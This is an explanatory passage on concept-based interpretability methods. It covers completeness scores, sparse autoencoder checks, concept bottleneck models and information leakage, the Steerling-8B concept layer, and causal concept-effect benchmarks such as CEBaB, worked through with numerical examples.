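A photograph with activations (3, 1) has u₁ ≈ 2.83 and u₂ ≈ −1.41. We can recover the old values using a₁ = (u₁ − u₂) / √2 and a₂ = (u₁ + u₂) / √2, so R, F and C are all zero. The zebra score is √2u₁ − √2u₂, and its two terms contribute 4 and 2, which add up to the correct 6.

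The explanation is useless even though it satisfies every guarantee. The direction u₁ is a blend of stripes and grass that nobody would name, yet it gets two thirds of the credit in a network that ignores grass. Any other angle also gives a complete set, as does any reversible scrambling of the activations. The score of Yeh and colleagues trims low values, but a user can avoid this by setting the threshold to zero and including each direction with its opposite. Kůr and colleagues state that the meaning of concepts needs a separate evaluation.

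*When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) proves that principal component analysis and independent component analysis are guaranteed to find the right axes only when the true components are statistically independent. Stripes and grass, for example, are not independent, because zebras tend to stand on grass.

Researchers who use sparse autoencoders hope instead that only the right directions allow a good reconstruction with few entries active at once. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of them active at a time. They gave four kinds of autoencoder the correct number of directions and the correct sparsity. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four accounted for about 71% of the variance in the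 activations, but three had found only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth had found 43%.

An experiment on a real language model compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose directions had to stay close to random starting values. At one setting, the restricted version explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the ordinary one. Its entries were about as easy for another language model to describe, scoring 0.88 compared with 0.90. The restriction still left room for a good deal of learning, and when the directions could not move at all, the explained variance fell to 58%. So learning the directions helps, but a good reconstruction is weak evidence that an autoencoder has learned the right ones.

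### Better scores, better results?

If reconstruction were a good stand-in for usefulness, autoencoders that rebuild activations better would also do better at practical tasks. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, compared over 200 sparse autoencoders on eight measures. One of these closely resembles the completeness score:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

H is the language model's ordinary error at predicting the next word, H* is its error when it runs on rebuilt activations, and H₀ is its error with the activations set to zero.

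Karvonen and colleagues found that gains on such stand-ins did not reliably improve practical performance. A design called Matryoshka, which learns broad and narrow concepts together, was slightly worse at reconstruction than the best alternatives but came first on five of the eight measures, mainly those that test whether separate concepts have separate entries. For most other designs, a larger dictionary improved reconstruction but made that separation worse. They also describe an extreme case in which an autoencoder with unlimited entries, only one of them active at a time, could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly by acting as a lookup table with one "concept" for every input.

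Two of Matryoshka's five wins are now doubtful. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited the suite, which Chanin had helped to build, and concluded that researchers should stop using two of its measures. Both test what happens to simple classifiers when a user switches off the entries for one concept. With 500 entries switched off, both scores fell as the autoencoders trained, as if training made them worse. Most of the other measures were too noisy to distinguish similar autoencoders. Reconstruction error was the steadiest measure in the audit, which may be part of why researchers keep optimising it. The audit weakens the case for Matryoshka more than it weakens the warning about stand-ins, which Korznikov and colleagues' results independently support.

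### Grass and cows

A concept can make sense, score highly and still play no part in the network's decision. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) showed that image recognition of the time worked for cows on alpine pasture but missed or misclassified cows on a beach. In an extreme version, a classifier would output "cow" whenever it detected grass. Its activations would also encode the animal's shape, but h would not use that information.

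A network labels a photograph "cow" exactly when it contains grass. Half of the test photographs show cows, and grass appears in 95% of those and 5% of the others. A user who suspects that the network recognises cows by their shape computes the completeness of the single concept "cow-shaped". The concept matches the network's output for 95% of the photographs, so with chance at 0.5 the score is (0.95 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.90. This score seems to confirm the user's suspicion, even though the network doesn't use shape. The concept would never match the output for photographs of cows on a beach without grass.

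More test photographs of the same kind won't help determine whether the network uses the cow's shape or the grass, because the two appear together in those as well. We have to intervene, for instance by removing the grass and leaving the cow. The same uncertainty applies to the grass concept that Yeh and colleagues found in the animal photographs, since the network could be using something that usually comes with grass.

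This calculation compared the concept with the network's own outputs. Yeh and colleagues compare concepts with the true labels, which gives "cow-shaped" an even higher score. The concept gives the right label for every photograph, while the network is right for 95% of them, so the score is (1 − 0.5) / (0.95 − 0.5) ≈ 1.11. A score above 1 means that the concept predicts the labels better than the network does, which doesn't help explain the network's mistakes. The network's outputs, which Kůr and colleagues use, are the better target for an explanation.

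### How much work the map does

The score also depends on which maps g the user allows. Suppose a layer's three activations are two coin flips and their XOR, and the rest of the network uses only the XOR. A user tests the two flips as concepts. A linear g can get at most three of the four combinations right, which gives a score of (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. A two-layer g can compute XOR and scores 1. The network and the concepts are the same in both cases, and the score rises only because the two-layer g recomputes the XOR that φ had already computed.

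Yeh and colleagues keep h fixed, but this is a weak safeguard when g has 500 hidden units, because g can compute the answer from the concept scores and then output whatever activations make h produce that answer. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows an extreme form of this problem in a related test, which checks whether a network carries out a given algorithm. If the map between the network and the algorithm is unrestricted, then under mild conditions any algorithm matches any network perfectly. In experiments, the match was nearly perfect even for networks with random weights. It also held on new data, so the map had not merely memorised examples.

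Information can also be present in a form that nobody can follow. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) uses a completeness score that measures how much of the information about the label the concepts contain. Its example is a model whose linear final layer takes named concepts and one extra number computed by a neural network. Suppose only the extra number has a nonzero weight. If that number depends only on information the concepts also contain, the completeness score is 1, even though the final layer uses none of the concepts.

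### What a low score shows

Despite these objections, a low completeness score still counts against a set of concepts. If the output depended only on those concepts, some function could recover it from the concept scores, so if no function can, the output must depend on something else. In practice, a user has only the best function that training could find, which may not be the best possible one. A more flexible function therefore makes a low completeness score more convincing and a high one less convincing.

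Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) applied this in *ELUDE* to a network that classifies scenes. They tried to reproduce the network's outputs with a linear model based on 112 labelled attributes, such as "bed" and "sky". They first measured how well a linear model could reproduce those outputs from the network's full activations, because the labelled photographs came from a different collection than the network's training data.

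| Network's task | Outputs reproduced from attributes | With full activations |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor or outdoor | 95.7% | 97.7% |
| 16 kinds of scene | 46.2% | 78.0% |

Six attributes (sky, floor, tree, wall, building and ceiling) were enough for the first task. For the second task, the attributes reproduced 99% of the network's "home or hotel" answers but none of its answers for seven other kinds of scene. Some of this gap may come from the linear model, which can't combine attributes in complicated ways, rather than from missing concepts.

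Ramaswamy and colleagues then found that eight more directions in the activations were enough to complete the explanation. To see what was missing from the list of attributes, they inspected the photographs furthest along those directions. Some showed bowling alleys and others showed buildings that looked like castles, neither of which was on the list.

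## Does building a model on named concepts make its explanations complete?

The missing bowling alleys and castles became apparent only after the scene classifier was finished. A concept bottleneck model should prevent such gaps, because its last stage takes only named concept scores as input. The scores therefore determine the output exactly, so they are complete by construction, and there is no need to train a map to measure how much they recover. However, a score can contain information beyond the concept it is named for.

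### Training and correcting the model

φ usually outputs each concept score as a probability between 0 and 1, and h often combines the scores in a simple weighted sum. Training has to reduce both the error in the concepts and the error in the class, and there are three ways to do it:

- Independent training. φ learns to predict the concept labels, while h learns to predict the class from the true concept labels. The two stages meet only at run time.
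- Sequential training. φ learns first, and h then learns from φ's predicted scores.
- Joint training. φ and h learn together, and the program minimises a weighted sum of the two errors.

The user can correct a concept at run time, such as a bone spur in the knee x-ray model, by overwriting its score and running h again. Espinosa Zarlenga (*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, 2026) adds that a correction can also work as a hint, since a radiologist may know about the bone spurs before the model processes the image.

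In some models, h receives an unbounded score z for each concept instead of the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Setting that probability to exactly 1 would require an infinite z. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) explains that the usual workaround is to set z to the 95th percentile of the concept's scores for "present" and the 5th percentile for "absent".

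### How a beak score can contain the species

Suppose a model has to distinguish four equally common kinds of bird: herons, storks, sparrows and finches. Its only concept is "long beak". Herons and storks have long beaks and the other two do not. The concept's true value always leaves two possible species, so a model that used only this value would be right half the time.

Joint training can exceed that limit. Suppose φ outputs 0.51 for herons, 0.53 for storks and 0.10 for the small birds. Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so the concept accuracy is 100%. But h can now separate herons from storks with a cut at 0.52, and the model classifies 75% of the photographs correctly. A user who sees "long beak: 0.53" will read it as mild doubt about the beak, but the score identifies the bird as a stork. The concept error pushes both scores towards 1, but scores of 0.97 and 0.99 would still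 distinguish the two species.

This extra information is called leakage, and it can cause a user's accurate correction to make the prediction worse. For example, if a user looks at a heron, confirms that the beak is long and sets the score to 1, the score crosses the cut and the model changes its answer from "heron" to "stork".

*CBM-Bench* measures concept-to-label leakage, which for concept i is

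CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(cᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ*; y)] / H(y)).

Here cᵢ is the predicted score, cᵢ* is the true concept value and y is the class. H(y) is the uncertainty about the class in bits, and I is the number of bits by which knowing the concept reduces it. Four equally likely species give H(y) = 2. The true value of "long beak" halves the possibilities, which removes 1 bit. The predicted score identifies herons and storks outright, removing 2 bits, and narrows the other half of the photographs to two species, removing 1 bit. The average is 1.5 bits, so

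CTL = (1.5 − 1) / 2 = 0.25.

A model's leakage is the average of the leakage of its concepts. Interconcept leakage applies the same idea to the information one concept's score contains about another concept.

The short concept list created an incentive for leakage. If the list had included "red beak", h could have used that concept to distinguish the storks from the herons. A longer list removes this incentive, but Almudévar and colleagues argue that leakage is still possible because training rewards each score for predicting its concept and does not penalise anything else the score contains. In the worst case, a score could encode the entire photograph, for example in its later decimal places, and still predict the concept perfectly. In statistical terms, training makes the score sufficient for the concept but not necessarily minimal.

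To fix this, they add a third training term that pulls each concept's score towards a fixed value, 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. If herons and storks both score exactly 3 for a concept, the score cannot also encode the species. Corrections also become well defined, because the user enters 3 or −3 instead of a percentile.

### What the 2026 benchmarks measured

*CBM-Bench* compares three "hard" models, which pass only zeros and ones to h, with three "soft" models, which pass continuous scores. One of the soft models is the remedy just described. Hard models leaked almost nothing on any of the three datasets, and soft models always leaked more. The accuracies show what the hard models gave up:

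| Photographs | Hard models | Soft models | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| Objects with labelled parts (Pascal-Part) | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |
| Objects with labelled parts (PartImageNet) | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |

PartImageNet has only 40 concepts for 158 classes. A classifier given the true concept values reached about 12% accuracy, so the soft models must owe most of their 71–75% to information the concepts do not contain. This gap of about sixty points makes it hard to believe *CBM-Bench*'s suggestion that the soft models' high accuracy in predicting concepts, 98–99%, probably limits leakage. The leakage formula may also understate leakage, because it is applied to one concept at a time and misses information that appears only when h combines several scores.

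Almudévar and colleagues' remedy had the highest class accuracy of the six methods on birds, 74%. Better concept prediction can't explain this, because the remedy's concept accuracy was only 72%, against 95–96% for the other five.

A named score can also mislead for reasons other than leakage. One test in the suite uses synthetic pictures of birds with one feature replaced by that of another species. The models detected the new feature only 28–34% of the time, which is worse than guessing. They may have learned to recognise the species and then output its usual list of features. If so, the models infer the concepts from the species, and the concepts can't explain how the models identified it.

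Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, built a test with a known answer. They drew fictional robots of two types, "Glorps" and "Drents", and determined the type by a rule based on body parts such as the head, the mouth and the feet, which could be pointy or flat. In one version, instead of describing the feet as pointy or flat, the concept list named the six foot shapes in the training pictures, as a human annotator might have done. In the test pictures, 40% of the robots had one of four other foot shapes.

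The researchers trained four kinds of concept model on this flawed list. The standard model gives each concept one score, while the embedding and probabilistic models give each concept several numbers. The energy-based model learns how well a type, a picture and a set of concepts fit together. The leakage figures below come from one training run and the accuracies from ten.

| Model | Concept-to-label leakage | Interconcept leakage | Accuracy | Accuracy with every concept corrected |
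|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.052 | 0.012 | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| Embedding | 0.098 | 0.024 | 85.8% | 87.6% |
| Probabilistic | 0.108 | 0.041 | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| Energy-based | 0.002 | 0.000 | 74.0% | 84.3% |

The energy-based model appears almost free of leakage because it predicts the type directly from the picture and uses the concepts only after someone corrects one. Until then, the prediction does not need the concept scores, so they contain nothing extra, and a user who took them as the reason for the prediction would be wrong. The formula does not detect this problem because it compares the scores with the labels and does not measure how h uses them.

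A leakage measure can also give a false alarm. The standard model had measurable leakage, but its accuracy did not change when Skirzyński and colleagues rounded its concept scores to 0 or 1. They had trained its last stage on true concept values, so that stage had never learned to use the extra information in unrounded scores.

This rounding test seems more useful than the formula because it measures whether the model relies on leaked information. Rounding doesn't change whether a concept is predicted present or absent, so any loss of accuracy must come from removing other information in the scores. When the concept labels came from an image-text model instead of the known rule, rounding lowered the concept model's accuracy by 11.3 points on the robots selected for correction. Entering the true values lowered it by 14.7 points, so most of that loss would have occurred from rounding alone,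 without correcting any predictions.

The same thing happened in a single run on photographs of 25 bird species. A model with machine-made concept labels was right 84.8% of the time, but correcting all its concepts cut its accuracy to 44.5%. The same correction raised the accuracy of a model with human labels from 39.6% to 70.6%. Anyone choosing by accuracy alone would pick the first model, although its named concepts explain much less of what it does.

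### Should leakage be removed?

People who want to eliminate leakage argue that it makes corrections unpredictable, prevents users from reconstructing the reasoning from the concept scores, and lets the model learn shortcuts that fail on new kinds of data. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that concept lists are nearly always incomplete in practice, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. Banning leakage then produces models too inaccurate to use, like the hard models on PartImageNet. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes allowing "benign" leakage and training the model to also predict well after a user has corrected every concept. According to the paper, such models can stay accurate and still respond to corrections.

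The argument for banning unnamed information is strongest when the listed concepts are enough for the task, or when the user would rather have a less accurate model than an unexplained answer. Espinosa Zarlenga assumes that accuracy must not be sacrificed, and that a model counts as interpretable if its concepts are accurate and correcting them improves its predictions. The second assumption is weaker, because a model can respond well to corrections and still base most of its uncorrected predictions on unnamed information.

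Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that with an incomplete list of concepts, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. This seems wrong for hard models. A hard model that is right 10% of the time still computes every answer, including the wrong ones, from its named concepts, so they explain its output completely, though they don't explain the correct label. A good model would need information missing from the incomplete list, so the named concepts would explain only part of its output.

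The robot results are another reason for caution about relying on leakage to fill gaps. An ordinary network reached 88% accuracy, and none of the four concept models beat it with the flawed list, even after perfect corrections. Information about the unfamiliar feet had leaked into the embedding model, since a separate classifier could tell from the embeddings with 99% accuracy whether such a foot was pointy. But the model's last stage made little use of this information because it had learned only from the six familiar shapes.

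### Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, is the largest attempt so far to build concepts into a model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They work at Guide Labs, which developed the model, so the measurements below are the developer's own. Most language models write from left to right, but Steerling-8B starts with a block of 64 blanks and fills them in over several steps, in any order.

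Just before the output, a concept layer splits the activations into three parts:

φ(x) = k + u + ε

The known part, k, is a sum over more than 33,000 named concepts, whose names and labels come from an automated pipeline called Atlas. Each concept has a learned direction, and the layer multiplies it by a score between 0 and 1. The unknown part, u, works the same way but uses about three times as many unnamed concepts, which the model learns during training. The residual, ε, is whatever remains after the other two parts are subtracted. In the final version, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts are active for each word or piece of a word.

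The last step is linear, so the score for a candidate word y, with weights w_y, splits in the same way:

score of y = k · w_y + u · w_y + ε · w_y

The sum is exact because ε is defined as φ(x) − k − u, so the three parts always add up to the original activations, however badly the concepts fit. Vielhaben and colleagues made their sums exact in the same way. Because ε restores the original activations, removing the concept layer at run time would not change the output. Unlike a true bottleneck, which would block whatever the concepts don't cover, this layer lets it through as ε.

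Madsen and colleagues give the concepts a real role through training. They randomly delete parts of the residual, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later, so that the model learns to work without it. Removing the residual altogether would have sent every prediction through the two sets of concepts, but when they tried this, the model became so much less capable that they kept the residual.

To measure how much of a prediction goes through the concepts, they add the sizes of the known and unknown contributions, ignoring signs, and divide by the total size of all three. Steerling-8B scores 0.876 before instruction training, which leaves about 12% for the residual. The figure combines known and unknown concepts, and three invented cases show how little it reveals about the named ones:

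| Known | Unknown | Residual | Score of the word | Share through concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 0.88 |
| 4 | −4 | 1 | 1 | 0.89 |

In the second case, named concepts supply only a quarter of the score. In the third, the known and unknown parts cancel, so the score equals the residual, yet the share is the highest of the three. An explanation of this kind can account for the output exactly and still consist mostly of unnamed contributions.

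The named part can leak too. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The contribution attributed to it is numerically correct, but its name describes only part of what it encodes. To prevent this, they began training with the labelled concept values in place of the predicted ones, as in independent training. They later used the labelled values only half the time, and not at all over the last 150 billion words and word pieces, because no labels are available when people use the model. This means leakage can return. A further training term keeps the known and unknown parts from overlapping, but it would not detect gender encoded within "sports".

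Users can push the model towards a concept by adding its direction to the activations, which is the closest equivalent to correcting a score. At first, about a third of the concepts tested never switched on, however hard the researchers pushed. After they trained the model with such changes, a language model acting as judge gave its texts 1.25 out of 2 for expressing the concept and 1.06 for quality. Naming the concept in the prompt had scored 0.91 and 1.59 on the earlier version. The built-in concepts therefore give stronger control than a prompt but make the text considerably less fluent.

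### Does the cost grow with size?

Madsen and colleagues trained many smaller models with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power. They conclude that the layer imposes a small penalty that stays the same as models grow. The layer makes up a smaller share of larger models, falling from about 89% of the parameters in a model with a ten-million-parameter backbone to 4% in Steerling-8B. Curves fitted to the smaller models predicted a final error of 2.61 for Steerling-8B. The actual error was 2.72, so the forecast was optimistic but good for such a large extrapolation.

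All four interpretability measures also improved with scale. Larger models detected the labelled concepts more accurately, kept known and unknown parts more separate, and sent more of each prediction through the concepts. The words each known concept promoted matched its name better. For Steerling-8B, a language model rated this match 3.77 out of 5.

It is less clear whether the residual would eventually disappear. A curve based on computing power alone predicts that the share through concepts will approach 1. A second curve, which treats model size and amount of training data separately, fits the small models much better and levels off at about 0.86. Steerling-8B's share of 0.876 is slightly above that level and below the 0.915 that the first curve predicted for it, so the second curve looks more believable. If it is right, a residual of more than a tenth would remain at any model size.

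On standard benchmarks, Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling-8B with open models of similar size, released between 2023 and 2025:

| Model | Average before instruction training (7 tests) | Average after it (6 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not compared |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
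| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

They describe the model's score in the first column as within about 10% of the other models' average, which is fair, since that average is 57.8, about 6 points higher. After instruction training, which teaches a model to follow requests, the gap grows to 12 points, or about a quarter of the others' average of 45.4. The concept layer can't explain the whole gap, because the other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. They also learned from different data, so the table can't show how much of the gap the layer causes. A comparison with a model of the same size, trained on the same data without the layer, would measure the layer's effect directly.

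## How is the causal effect of a concept on a model measured?

Restaurants with bad food often have bad service too, so reviews that complain about one tend to complain about the other. A model that predicts star ratings from reviews may therefore seem to use comments about service when it uses only comments about food.

Suppose the model predicts 5 stars whenever a review praises the food and 1 star whenever it criticises it. Of the reviews with good service, 90% praise the food and the rest criticise it, so the average prediction is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6 stars. Of those with bad service, only 20% praise the food, so the average is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 stars. Rewriting every remark about service would not change any prediction, so service has no causal effect on the predictions even though the two averages differ by 2.8 stars.

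Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, produced this kind of error with simple pictures. They trained a network to classify pictures of a single bar as horizontal or vertical. In the training data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. The network still learned to ignore colour, and its answer did not change when the researchers recoloured a bar. TCAV nevertheless gave colour a score of 1.0, the highest possible. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the correlation between colour and orientation caused the error. Entanglement would explain this if most of the green example pictures showed vertical bars.

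### Observing a concept and setting it

A structural causal model is a set of equations that state how each variable arises from its causes. Wu, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, describe one for restaurant reviews, which has this form:

food = g₁(u), service = g₂(u), ambiance = g₃(u), noise = g₄(u)

x = g(food, service, ambiance, noise, v)

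output = f(x)

Here u is the reviewer's experience of the restaurant, v covers the writing, such as its style and length, and x is the text. Each concept can be positive, negative or, if the review doesn't reveal it, unknown. A causal graph shows the same structure with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The last equation, f, belongs to the model being explained, while the others describe how reviews come about.

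We observe bad service by selecting the reviews that report it. Many of these reviews come from bad evenings, so they also report bad food. We can instead set service to bad by replacing its equation with "service = negative" and leaving the other equations unchanged, so the quality of the food doesn't change. Causal researchers write this intervention as do(service = negative).

Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, distinguish three roles that other variables can play:

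- A confounder affects both the concept and the output. The reviewer's experience is one, since a bad evening worsens the service and also lowers the predicted rating through the food. An estimate has to hold confounders fixed.
- A mediator lies on the path from the concept to the output. If loud music makes a room unpleasant, then ambiance is a mediator between noise and the rating. Holding it fixed removes part of the effect of noise.
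- A collider is something that the concept and the output both affect, and an estimate should not hold it fixed. Suppose a website features only reviews that report rude service or get a low predicted rating. Every featured review with polite service then has a low rating, so politeness seems to lower ratings.

### The average effect and the individual effect

Goyal and colleagues define the causal concept effect, CaCE, as the difference between two averages under intervention. For a concept C that changes from value c to value c′, it is

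CaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)],

where E is the average over all the texts that the equations could produce. In the example above, suppose that half the reviews have good service. Then 55% of all reviews praise the food, and this share stays the same whichever value we give to service. Both averages are 1 + 4 × 0.55 = 3.2 stars, so the CaCE of service is 0, as it should be.

Effects in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. In the two-input XOR example, each input has a causal concept effect (CaCE) of 0, although changing it always flips the output.

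Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, therefore concentrate on the individual causal concept effect, ICaCE, which concerns one actual text x written after one experience u:

ICaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′, U = u)] − f(x)

For XOR this gives +1 or −1, depending on the input. The formula still contains an average because a reviewer could describe the same evening in many ways. When f outputs a probability for each of the five star ratings, the effect is a list of five changes in probability.

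### The review that nobody wrote

In a drug trial, each patient either takes the drug or doesn't, so doctors never see both outcomes for the same person. Wu and colleagues point out that measuring a concept's effect on a neural network involves a similar problem. Anyone can run the network on two texts and compare the outputs, but nobody observes the second text, which is what the same writer would have written if the concept had been different. Suppose a diner met a rude waiter and wrote a review. We can't know what the same diner would have written after meeting a friendly waiter. Replacing "rude" with "friendly" is one guess, but a happier diner might have described the dessert and not mentioned the waiter at all.

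Goyal and colleagues could redraw the pictures of coloured bars to change a concept. For ordinary photographs, they trained a second network to generate pictures with and without the concept. They had considered the standard method of comparing only cases that share the same confounders, but nobody can list all the confounders of a street scene. Holding the pixels fixed doesn't work either, because the concept acts through the pixels. The second network learns from the same correlated data, so it may add cars when it is meant to add only bicycles.

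### CEBaB: people write the missing reviews

Abraham and colleagues paid crowdworkers to rewrite 2,299 real reviews from the booking site OpenTable, each as if a single aspect of the meal had been different. A typical task was to make the description of the service positive, or to remove every sign of what the service was like. In their toy example, a review that praises the lobster and the decor but complains of a rude waiter is rewritten to praise the waiter too, and its rating rises from 4 stars to 5.

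The result, CEBaB (Causal Estimation-Based Benchmark), contains 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five people labelled each text for each of the four concepts, and five rated it from 1 to 5 stars. In 99% of the edits, at least three of the five labellers gave the edited concept its intended value. Each test uses a pair of texts that come from the same original and differ in the label of one concept. The estimated effect for a pair is the change in the model's output, f(x′) − f(x), where x′ is the text with the new value.

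The researchers trained several networks to predict the star rating, using only one version of each training review so that the networks could not learn the effects by comparing versions. One was BERT, a language model that is very small by current standards. The table compares how much people's ratings and BERT's predictions rose, on average, when a concept went from negative to positive.

| Concept | People's ratings, in stars | BERT's predictions, in stars |
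|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues call the two columns well aligned, and the concepts are in the same order in both, but BERT reacted to service about 45% more strongly than people did and to ambiance about 37% more. One possible reason is that BERT learned to treat good service as a sign of a good restaurant overall. An explanation of BERT should report 1.42 for service, because it describes the network rather than the diners.

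### Scoring an explanation

To score an explanation method, Abraham and colleagues ask it to predict the effect for each pair. They measure the distance between the predicted effect e and the estimated one t, and average it over all pairs. They use three distances, where ‖t‖ is the length of t, the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

- L2 distance: ‖t − e‖. It depends on both the direction and the size of the effect.
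- Cosine distance: 1 − (t · e) / (‖t‖ ‖e‖). It depends only on direction, and runs from 0 for the same direction through 1 for a right angle to 2 for the opposite direction.
- Norm difference: | ‖t‖ − ‖e‖ |. It depends only on size.

Suppose a model chooses between three classes, and changing a concept has the true effect t = (0.5, 0, −0.5), which moves 0.5 of probability from the third class to the first. An explanation predicts e = (0.25, 0, −0.25), which has the right direction but half the size. The lengths of t and e are √0.5 ≈ 0.707 and √0.125 ≈ 0.354, and t · e = 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.25. The cosine distance is 1 − 0.25 / (√0.5 × √0.125) = 0. The L2 distance is the length of t − e = (0.25, 0, −0.25), which is about 0.354. The norm difference is 0.707 − 0.354, also about 0.354.

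| Predicted effect | Cosine | L2 | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 0, −0.25), half the size | 0 | 0.354 | 0.354 |
| (−0.5, 0, 0.5), the wrong way round | 2 | 1.414 | 0 |
| (0.01, −0.02, 0.01), almost nothing | 1 | 0.708 | 0.683 |

The second prediction has a perfect norm difference even though its direction is exactly opposite to that of the true effect. The third contains almost no information, yet its L2 distance is half that of the second. Because a method can keep its L2 error moderate by predicting almost no effect, no single column is enough to judge a method.

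### A simple baseline beats most methods

Abraham and colleagues compared six explanation methods with a simple matching baseline. To estimate what would happen if the service in a review were good, the baseline looks for another real review with good service and the same values for food, ambiance and noise. It then subtracts the model's output for the first review from its output for the second. These are the errors for BERT with five star ratings, where lower is better:

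| Method | How it estimates the effect | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Subtracts two random sets of probabilities | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Matching baseline | Uses another review with the desired concepts | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| CONEXP | Subtracts the average outputs of two groups of reviews | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| S-Learner | Fits a simple model from the four concepts to the output, then changes one concept | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
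| TCAV | Takes the derivative along the concept vector | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | Divides the output among the concepts | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| CausaLM | Trains a copy of the language model to lose the concept | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| INLP | Deletes the directions that reveal the concept | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

Four of the six methods (CONEXP, TCAV, ConceptSHAP and CausaLM) did no better than the baseline on any of the three distances. INLP roughly matched the baseline on L2 and cosine but was much worse at estimating the size of an effect. S-Learner had the lowest L2 error, and on another language model, GPT-2, it matched or beat the baseline on all three distances. But S-Learner is just a logistic regression on four concept labels, so it is hardly more complicated than the baseline.

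CONEXP compares reviews with good and bad service without holding the food fixed, which is the mistake described at the start of this section. Its cosine distance of 0.72 is still well below that of random guessing, because all four concepts in CEBaB affect the rating and better service raises it. If a model ignored service, CONEXP could still report that service had an effect.

TCAV's results look bad for concept vectors, but part of the failure comes from the set-up. Abraham and colleagues trained the vector for food, for example, to separate reviews that reveal the quality of the food from reviews that don't. That vector represents "mentions food", not "good food", so there is little reason to expect it to predict whether a change raises or lowers the rating. TCAV also had no information about which change it had to explain, whereas the baseline and S-Learner were given the concept's new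 value and predicted labels for all four concepts. TCAV's three scores resemble those of the almost empty prediction in the earlier table, which suggests that its estimated effects were mostly close to zero. If so, its respectable L2 error is little evidence that it estimates effects well.

ConceptSHAP had the worst L2 and cosine errors in the table, even though the four concepts together had a completeness score above 0.9 for every network tested. A high completeness score was therefore not enough for accurate estimates of the effect of changing one concept.

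The comparison covers one task, short texts and four small networks, but it gave researchers a common test. Wu and colleagues used CEBaB's edited reviews to train causal proxy models, which are separate networks that predict how the explained model would respond to a change.

### Imperfect edits

All these errors are measured against effects estimated from human edits, and a human edit is only a guess at the missing review. CEBaB contains 176 cases in which two edits started from the same review with the same goal. In most of them, the final ratings of the two edits differed by at most one star. Abraham and colleagues conclude that this noise has no major impact, which is reasonable for averages over hundreds of pairs. For a single review, however, a one-star difference is large, since it is about the average effect of service on people's ratings. Even a perfect explanation method would therefore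 have an error above zero, so the gap between 0.44 and 0 overstates the room for improvement.

Editors may also change more than the concept. Many edits in CEBaB altered around three quarters of the characters in a review. If editors also tend to fix spelling mistakes, the measured effect of "good food" includes the effect of good spelling. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) propose a remedy for reward models, which score language models' answers. They have a language model rewrite each text twice, first to change the concept and then to change it back, and compare the two rewrites with each other.

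Suppose a model gives a sloppy, negative film review a score of 2. A positive rewrite, which also corrects the typos, gets 5, and a second rewrite that makes the review negative again gets 3. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of 3, which includes the effect of correcting the typos. Comparing the two rewrites gives 2, which excludes it because both are free of typos. Reber and colleagues prove that comparing two rewrites gives the correct average effect if the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score adds to the effect of the concept. The second assumption fails if the model lowers the score more for typos in negative reviews than in positive ones. CEBaB already has part of this benefit because some of its pairs consist of two edited texts.

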